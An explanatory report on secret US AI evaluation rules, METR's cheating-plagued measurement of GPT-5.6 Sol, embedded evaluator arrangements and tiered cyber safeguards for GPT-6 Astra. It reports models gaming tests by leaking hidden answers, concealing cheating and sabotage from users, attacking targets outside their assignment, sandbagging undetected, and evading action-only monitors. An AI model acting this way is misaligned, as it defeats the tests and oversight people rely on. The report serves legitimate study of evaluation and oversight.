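The agencies had until 1 August to turn the June order into a working process. A White House official said they had met the deadline, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The official would not say how the government would disclose results, which measures it would use or when the framework would take effect, because the government was still discussing these points with the companies. The document is not public, and the tests and thresholds are classified.

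On 4 August, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to review the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, calls the version they reviewed the current draft but could not establish whether it was final. The government may have finished the document while the companies' part in it was still open to negotiation.

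This secrecy makes it hard to follow how the framework has been used since August. Outsiders can't compare a new model's published scores with the threshold, and they will learn that a model has been through the process only if the developer or the government announces it. Even an announcement may not show whether the framework was used. Google said on 21 July, before the framework was complete, that it had given the government its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. A similar statement in September could refer to the new framework or to an older arrangement like Google's.

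There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train a model to do badly on them and avoid being covered, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. These reasons don't apply to the rules on how long a review may last or who can be a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The combination is worse than either alone, because outsiders can't check whether companies are following a voluntary rule if the rule is secret.

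### Should the government choose the first users?

If nobody else is involved, the developer decides who gets a powerful model first, and it has a commercial interest in the choice. It may prefer large customers, investors or companies that will praise the model in public. Anthropic's first named Glasswing partners included Amazon and Google, both of which sell its models. Even Transformer, which called the June directive arbitrary, agreed that private companies should not decide which risks society has to bear. The public also can't vote out a company's board as it can a government.

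Officials may also know things that a developer does not. The NSA may have secret information about which foreign groups are attacking water companies, and could suggest that vulnerable companies get a model early. Developers are also unlikely to prioritize rural hospitals and community banks, which the June order names. These are good reasons to let the government add customers to the early-access list. It is less clear why it should be able to remove them, unless it has evidence that a particular customer is dangerous.

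The usefulness of early access also depends on its length. Thirteen days gave CAISI time to test GPT-5.6's safeguards but gave defenders only a very short head start. Project Glasswing had already shown that volunteer maintainers need far longer to repair their software. A two-week preview for 20 organisations could have helped almost nobody except a few well-staffed companies. OpenAI's complaint that the process kept tools from defenders is therefore fair, but the delay was so short that the loss was modest.

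Favouritism is a more serious concern. The Trump administration had been in conflict with Anthropic since before June, and had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". When Fable 5 went offline, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated and said events kept proving that he was right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans at that point to put similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Two weeks later it restricted GPT-5.6, which counts against the idea that it was only punishing a company it disliked. But OpenAI got a polite request, while Anthropic got a binding order. Without published criteria, nobody can tell whether the difference reflected a grudge, the risks, or Anthropic's reported refusal to withdraw the model.

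Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and later became a critic, argued more broadly in Roytburg and Nolan's article that since Mythos the United States has had an informal licensing regime without consistent rules or clear limits on the state's power. A customer left off the GPT-5.6 list had no published reason to dispute and nowhere to appeal. The same is true of a customer whom Anthropic turns down for Glasswing, but that customer can go to OpenAI. A government that supervises every American developer could keep the customer away from all of them.

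Foreign customers are in the weakest position, since the US government does not answer to them. In June, the order cut off allied countries' security teams along with everyone else. The Japanese developer Sakana soon advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare, which argues that the loss of trust abroad will be hard to repair. If export controls drive foreign companies to models whose weights they can download, the US government will have no say over how they use those models, and each use of the controls will make them less effective.

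Despite its complaints, Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical evidence. Rozenshtein agrees that Congress would have to create such a process. S&P Global reported that at Kessler's hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules for all. Kessler expected more rules for frontier models but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

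The White House could publish the criteria for trusted partners, a time limit for each review and the name of an official who hears appeals. It could do this without waiting for Congress or revealing any classified tests. Supporters of the present approach say that a voluntary scheme that works now is better than a law that arrives years late, but a less secretive voluntary scheme is also possible.

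## METR and GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026: what outside evaluators can test

On 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations, METR published its own evaluation of Sol, the flagship model. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. It tried to measure Sol's ability but got three very different results because the model kept cheating.

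### What OpenAI gave METR

METR (2026) tested Sol through OpenAI's API. METR had access to the final checkpoint (the weights OpenAI had settled on) and a "railfree" version. METR did not define "railfree", but it presumably means that OpenAI had removed some of the usual safeguards. METR could also read Sol's raw chain of thought, the working the model writes out before it answers. Ordinary customers see a summary at most. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its Codex harness and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

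METR did not report how long it had access to the model. A team with a few days can run fewer long tasks, and read fewer results closely, than a team with a month.

METR's evaluators worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR understood informally that the staff would check for confidential information and not try to change its conclusions. It says the review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

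Suppose Northfield tells an evaluator, in confidence, that Larch once disabled a security monitor inside the company. The evaluator concludes that Larch is dangerous, and Northfield refuses to let it publish this. The public then sees a report about Larch's coding skills that looks just like one for a model with no such incident. Readers can learn from METR's candour that such a case is possible, but not whether one has occurred.

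### How a time horizon is calculated

METR summarises a model's ability as a 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model with a four-hour horizon might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a skilled person four hours.

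METR has a set of more than 100 software tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The model attempts them, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve to the results:

> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*s*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon and *s* controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the *h* and *s* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half for any *s*, so *h* is the 50 per cent horizon.

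If Larch has a horizon of four hours and *s* is 1, it should complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. The curve lets METR use all its data, including the short tasks, to estimate a single horizon. METR can also calculate a horizon longer than any task in the set, but that estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape at task lengths nobody has tested.

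### Three answers from the same attempts

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In some tasks, Sol hid code in intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on its ReAct harness, a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and looks at the result.

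| How METR treats detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years.

A made-up example shows how one set of attempts can produce such a spread. Larch makes 20 attempts at one-hour tasks and succeeds honestly in 16. In 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 4, fails in 8 and cheats in 8. With only two task lengths, the best-fitting curve passes exactly through both success rates.

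| Treatment of the 8 cheating attempts | Success on 16-hour tasks | Larch's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 4 of 20 | 4 hours |
| Discarded | 4 of 12 | About 6 hours |
| As successes | 12 of 20 | About 50 hours |

In the last row, Larch succeeds at more than half of even the longest tasks. The curve therefore falls to 50 per cent only well past 16 hours, where it is so flat that a tiny change in the results moves the estimate a long way. One more success, 13 instead of 12, would raise the horizon from 50 hours to 150. METR had the same problem with Sol, and said that 270 hours was well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

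None of the three treatments is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have done the task honestly, when it may have found a shortcut first. It also depends on METR catching the cheating, since any cheating it missed counted as success. Discarding the attempts probably inflates the estimate, because cheating is most useful on tasks a model can't otherwise do, so the discarded attempts would include a disproportionate number of likely failures. It also left METR with no data on Sol for several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. Counting cheating as success credits Sol for finding holes in the test environment, which is a real skill but not the one the task was meant to measure.

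METR did not call any of the figures a robust measurement. It added that the wording of its prompts and instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so even the cheating rate depends partly on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) supports this caution. It reports that Britain's AISI found attempted cheating in 12 per cent of Sol's samples on its cybersecurity tests, slightly less than the 15 per cent it found for GPT-5.5. Sol was therefore unusually prone to cheating on METR's tasks but not on AISI's.

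### What METR concluded without a reliable score

METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and that it fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The judgement may well be correct, but METR had to rely on OpenAI for those scores, even though this was the question that mattered most for the company's policy.

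OpenAI reported METR's finding fairly but selectively. In the system card, it mentioned the unusually high rate of cheating but omitted all three horizons. It suggested that the cheating might reflect better instruction-following and greater persistence, which can lead a model to keep going after it has run out of permitted methods. METR had described the same behaviour less favourably, as cheating and concealing misbehaviour.

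METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly. If OpenAI's monitoring could catch Sol cheating, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR also warned that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, since that model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. This reasoning is sound because a well-behaved model and one that evades its monitors can have clean records that look the same from outside. METR said that a traditional evaluation before release cannot tell them apart. An evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

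### What other outsiders can test

Governments can get access that METR lacks, and most academics get much less.

| | Version and timing | View of the reasoning | Safeguards | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, for Sol | Before the public launch | Raw | A "railfree" version | OpenAI had to approve |
| CAISI | Often before release | Not public | Often reduced or removed | Few results |
| AISI, for Sol | Before the public launch | Full | Not stated for Sol; off in some tests of other models | OpenAI summarised the results |
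| Most academics | After general availability | Summary at most | All on | No approval needed |

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has agreements with five developers. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, as MeriTalk notes, and the centre has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the other three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

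CAISI is one of the few bodies that could compare five developers' unreleased models on the same tests, but it publishes very little of what it learns. Secrecy is reasonable when testing whether a model can help design a weapon, but customers, foreign governments and rival evaluators then have to take reassurance from the fact that CAISI tested a model, without knowing what it found.

AISI shares more, at least through developers. It could read Sol's full reasoning, and some of its most useful results depended on this access. In one test, it gave Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. In its private reasoning, Sol often described its method as cheating, but it then played this down or left it out in its message to the user. It also appeared to anticipate how someone might check its work. AISI found that a monitor that saw only Sol's actions was much less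 reliable than one that could read its reasoning.

In another test, AISI placed Sol in the middle of a research project that an AI had already begun to sabotage. Sol actively continued the sabotage about 1 per cent of the time, the same rate as GPT-5.5. In 76 per cent of those cases it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not mention it to the user, so an outsider who saw only the final messages would have missed most of them. AISI warned that Sol sometimes recognised that it was in a test, which limits what can be inferred from a low rate about ordinary use.

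Britain's AISI has tested some models, including GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards switched off. NIST reports that developers also frequently give models with weakened safeguards to CAISI in the US. Evaluators need this access because a refusal hides what the model can do. If Sol's classifiers block a request to attack a server, the tester learns that the classifiers work, but not whether Sol could have carried out the attack.

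### Testing through an ordinary account

Most academics could not try Sol until 9 July, and then only in its default configuration. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains what such testers miss. It distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and studies the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as its training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

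A black-box tester can prove that a model can do something by getting it to do it, but a failed attempt proves much less because a better prompt might have worked. A white-box tester can search for a working prompt systematically, using the model's internal calculations to see which changes to the input bring it closer to a forbidden answer. The tester can also fine-tune the model a little and see whether a missing ability appears, which would suggest that safety training had hidden the ability without removing it. An auditor with access to the training data could check whether it contained a benchmark's questions, which outsiders could not establish for o3.

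By this scheme, METR had somewhat more than black-box access to Sol. It had the raw reasoning and the railfree version, but it could not fine-tune the model or look inside it, and OpenAI's answers to the questionnaire were self-reported. Developers usually object that white-box access could leak the weights. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run white-box tools through a secure interface. This would address much of the security concern, but developers would still have a commercial one, since an auditor who can study a model's internals may learn how the developer built it.

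Academics also take a legal risk that METR and AISI do not. Someone who tests whether a model will help write malware has to ask it to, which the developer's terms usually forbid. The company may close the researcher's account, as it would a malicious user's, and the researcher may fear a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts, or at least to give them reasons and a fair appeal.

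A criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for applicants, so that the company would not have to judge every case itself. This would exclude capable hobbyists with no institution, though the legal promise could still cover them if they followed the disclosure rules.

A researcher who finds a fault also needs somewhere to report it. Longpre and colleagues (2025) argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI lags far behind computer security in handling such reports. They called for a standard report format, disclosure programmes at each developer and a way to pass reports to every company a flaw might affect. Sharing reports is particularly useful for jailbreaks, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on other companies' models, and telling only one developer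 leaves the others' customers unprotected.

### When the model is gone

Even a careful test loses much of its value if nobody can repeat it. Once a developer has switched off a closed model, other researchers can only read the original paper and rerun its questions on a successor. If the answers differ, they can't tell whether the first result was wrong or the successor behaves differently.

This happened to many researchers at once in March 2023, when OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, an early code-writing model with the same name as its later coding tool. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that about 100 papers had used Codex. After complaints, OpenAI kept it available to researchers through a special programme. This remedy was cheap and sensible, and a developer could promise the same for every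 model at launch.

METR's results on Sol may be even harder to repeat. The figures depend on one checkpoint, one harness and METR's own judgement of which attempts were cheating, and the public never had the railfree version. Open weights largely remove this problem. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025 as having had "no company involvement". METR did not need either company's permission, and another group with the same weights could check its work.

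### Who chooses the evaluators

METR could evaluate Sol because OpenAI gave it access. A developer that dislikes a report can give its next model to a more lenient evaluator, so an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without common rules and face possible conflicts of interest.

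Outside evaluators' dependence on developers is partly financial, though less so for METR than for most. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, but accepts free use of companies' models. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed around $71 million to it in the six months before August 2026. METR could withstand the loss of a developer's goodwill financially, but it would lose access to that developer's unreleased models.

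Some evidence suggests that criticism does not always end the relationship. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey of Anthropic's staff, meant to show how much AI was speeding up their work, had too few respondents and questions that were too coarse. Anthropic gave METR far more access in the following months. This counts against the strongest version of the objection but can't rule out a weaker one, because there may be no visible sign when an evaluator softens its findings or a developer never invites a critic.

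In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) at Stanford University proposed that a neutral board, instead of developers, decide which researchers get early access. The board could select a critic whom Northfield would never pick, and could turn down a friendly firm with a weak plan. It could also include subjects that interest the public more than the developer, such as a model's performance in minority languages. But Northfield would still have to supply the model, and the board couldn't force it to without a law. Someone would also have to choose the board. As of 2026, each developer still picks its own evaluators.

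### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to bringing in outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The accord's commitment is weaker, because its signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" but not necessarily to have one on site.

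Embedding is a response to the limits METR described in June. Someone inside a company can look at how it trained a model, read records of the model's internal use and ask staff what went wrong. Earlier visits had shown that this kind of access is useful. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published similar findings about OpenAI's monitoring in October. An API customer could not have found these weaknesses, because the monitoring systems weren't part of the product.

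### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Anthropic said it would pay for this directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

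On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds the details. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may dispute a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

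Anthropic plans three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. At the middle level, it gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR has the highest level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. For now, some evaluators are therefore freer to publish than others.

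Two METR reports of 5 November show how redaction works in practice. METR had studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had not conceded in its public report.

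METR could therefore disagree with Anthropic in public on an important point. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the missing details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said they were also commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are believable but hard for an outsider to separate, particularly when the company was about to sell shares to the public. Readers know what METR concluded and that it saw far more evidence than they did, so they have to decide how much to trust METR.

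McCandlish described this assessment as separate from the pledge to embed evaluators, but it shows the kind of report those evaluators might produce.

### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI announced its arrangements a month after Anthropic did. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, it named four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work against their developers unseen | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
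| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One selected run; a second study not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is a natural place to look for the habits METR saw in Sol. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, "based on what each evaluation needs". This is much more access than an API and a questionnaire provide, but less than an employee has, since an employee can investigate a suspicion in parts of the company that nobody thought to include in the agreement.

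thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI itself conceded in a footnote that METR's study would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions it describes come mostly from the companies' own announcements.

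Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential. Apollo could at least make a refusal public, which puts it in a better position than METR was in with Sol. The rule's weakness is that an employee who knows about a serious problem must still be willing to talk.

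That willingness is in doubt. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack in July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company. OpenAI said the three had improperly shared information during outside safety work. All three said the new terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled hearing auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", because Altman had already promised access. The three have a grievance, and outsiders can't judge whether the firings were fair. Fair or not, the firings give remaining staff a clear reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

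At the start of December, Anthropic had given one evaluator close to what Amodei promised, and OpenAI had signed four limited pilots. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six weeks as an initial exercise, which OpenAI hopes to follow with about eight more in early 2027 and broader access. If the pilots began when OpenAI announced them, Transluce will finish at the end of December and Apollo in March.

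## GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, 2026: different safeguards for different users

When OpenAI brought in assessors in November 2026, it was selling one model with different safeguards for different customers. GPT-6 Astra, its flagship since September, could write working attacks on software for some approved security teams but refused to do so for ordinary subscribers. Google varied the safeguards on Gemini 4 Argon in a similar way. A test result for either model therefore means little unless the reader knows which customers, if any, had the tested version.

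### From the August warning to the September launch

On Friday 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, which it was still developing, would reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra. The following Monday, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer security requests.

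The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* notes that both decisions came under the same policy, which covers how capable a model is, not who may use it. The decisions were consistent because OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber below Critical and gave it only to approved customers. But a capability rating doesn't measure what a model refuses or who can open an account, which also affect how much help a stranger can get from it.

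On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- The model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

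In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It built one attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. This evidence fits the first condition better than the second, although the first requires "many" systems. OpenAI made the judgement itself, and if the judgement was wrong, it was too cautious.

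A Critical rating required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it kept one large training run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden security requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which left fewer for the separate filters to block.

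The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would get the model "in the coming days". AWS would also offer it. In its *Safety overview* (2026), also published on 3 September, OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had "ever broadly deployed", although only the Daybreak organisations had access that day.

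OpenAI released Astra's most advanced security abilities on a separate schedule. It first gave them to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later through a tier called Daybreak Blue. Some defenders may therefore have had Astra for weeks before they could use it for the work they had joined Daybreak to do.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

The two Daybreak tiers, which OpenAI introduced on 10 August, relax different parts of its safeguards, which combine trained refusals with separate classifiers.

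OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders, which gives them a general-purpose model without the cyber classifiers for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking repairs. Daybreak Red offers a model OpenAI trained specially for security research, including writing exploits (code that turns a flaw into a working attack). A security team may need an exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous.

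| User in early September 2026 | Model | Cyber safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Account that OpenAI considers higher risk | GPT-6 Astra | Classifiers, and the model refuses more than usual |
| Ordinary paying customer | GPT-6 Astra | Classifiers and the usual trained refusals |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol, with Astra to follow | Trained refusals only |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Far fewer trained refusals |

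OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it had flagged as higher-risk. These accounts are easy to overlook because most coverage of tiered access concerns people who get more access than the public. An independent researcher whose tests look like attacks could be flagged, mistake the stricter behaviour for that of the normal product, and publish misleading results.

OpenAI's August test measured how often models responded to advanced requests, including getting round a login and chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 per cent, and Sol with Blue access to 2 per cent.

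At these rates, if customers sent 1,000 such requests, Sol itself would refuse about 980, and the classifiers would stop about five of the remaining 20. Removing the classifiers therefore makes almost no difference for requests of this kind. Blue should help more with routine defensive work, which Sol will do but a classifier may block by mistake. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for that work in its August announcement.

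The percentages also measure how often a model responds, not how well it does the job. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and asks for a full exploit. On the benchmark's standard setting, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, even though it refused 98 per cent of the attack requests in a different test. Context probably explains the difference, since one of the refused requests asked outright for a tool to get at a Mac user's protected browser data, while ExploitBench is a contained exercise.

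GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, an easier exploit-writing test, and OpenAI used it to find two flaws in V8 that Google had not known about. But it scored worse than Sol at finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. A Red customer would still have reasons to use the ordinary model for part of the job.

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* could not independently verify the response rates. OpenAI designed and ran the test, and did not say how many requests it contained. Anyone with an account could send Sol similar requests and see it refuse, but checking the 95 per cent figure would require Red access.

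OpenAI verifies applicants' identity, makes them attest to their intended use and monitors what they do. From September, it also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so that a stolen password alone wouldn't give an attacker access. The key protects an honest researcher's account, but OpenAI still depends on vetting and monitoring to guard against an approved user who turns to crime.

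Red customers can request a model by the name "gpt-daybreak-red-latest". OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a reference page for programmers, describes this name as an alias, and in early September it pointed to GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI can point the alias to a newer model later. This is convenient for security teams, but a researcher who records only the alias may not be able to tell afterwards which model produced the answers.

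### Which version each claim describes

OpenAI stated which version of Astra produced its main security results, a detail that had been hard to find for Llama 4. It said the exploit results reflected Blue access, "not the default production configuration". Readers who saw only a headline about a perfect score would have missed that distinction.

| Result for Astra | Version or set-up | Tester |
|---|---|---|
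| 100% on ExploitBench | Blue access | OpenAI |
| 91.5% of forbidden security requests refused | The model's trained refusals | OpenAI |
| No attempts to attack systems around a test | No active cyber safeguards | OpenAI |
| 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize's standard harness | ARC Prize |
| 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Harness using OpenAI's own features | ARC Prize |
| Simulated attack outside the assignment in 29.2% of runs | Pre-release version, cyber classifiers off | AISI |

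Sol scored 78.5 per cent on ExploitBench, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. The same article reports that the widely released Astra can review code for flaws but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, demonstrations that an attack works. An ordinary subscriber could not have reproduced Astra's perfect score, because the default version would have refused the task. That score is still the right one for judging the danger if someone stole Astra's weights or found a way round its refusals.

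The flaws in ExploitBench were already public, so Astra's training data might have included some of them. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff of 30 April. Astra did much better than Sol on this test while producing far less output, and it exploited two more flaws that nobody had reported. This result is stronger evidence than the perfect score, although the test belongs to OpenAI and outsiders can't repeat it.

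Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, which does not measure security skills, depended just as heavily on the set-up. On launch day, ARC Prize ran Astra in both a standard harness and one that used OpenAI's own features. Astra scored higher in the second, and a customer who plans to use those features may reasonably care more about that score, but only the standard score is comparable with a rival's.

### AISI's test with the classifiers off

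On 28 September, Britain's AISI reported tests of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment without being asked, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages could come from as few as 48 runs of each model, with 14 such attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Even with so few runs, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

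OpenAI had found the opposite pattern. It tested the models on the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and gave them a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

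One possible explanation for the different results is that OpenAI counted attempts, while AISI counted completed attacks. Suppose both models tried to attack outside targets in 35 per cent of AISI's runs. If Sol succeeded in about 18 per cent of its attempts and Astra in about 83 per cent, the results would be 6.3 and 29.2 per cent. Astra would then be more dangerous than Sol but no more inclined to attempt an attack. However, this can't explain why Astra made no attempts in OpenAI's test.

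OpenAI's choice of scenario may explain that. The company had applied the lessons of the Hugging Face attack to Astra's safeguards and training, so a test modelled on that attack should show any improvement most clearly. AISI's result suggests the improvement did not carry over fully to other situations. Astra may also have recognised that OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and that, when told to, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected.

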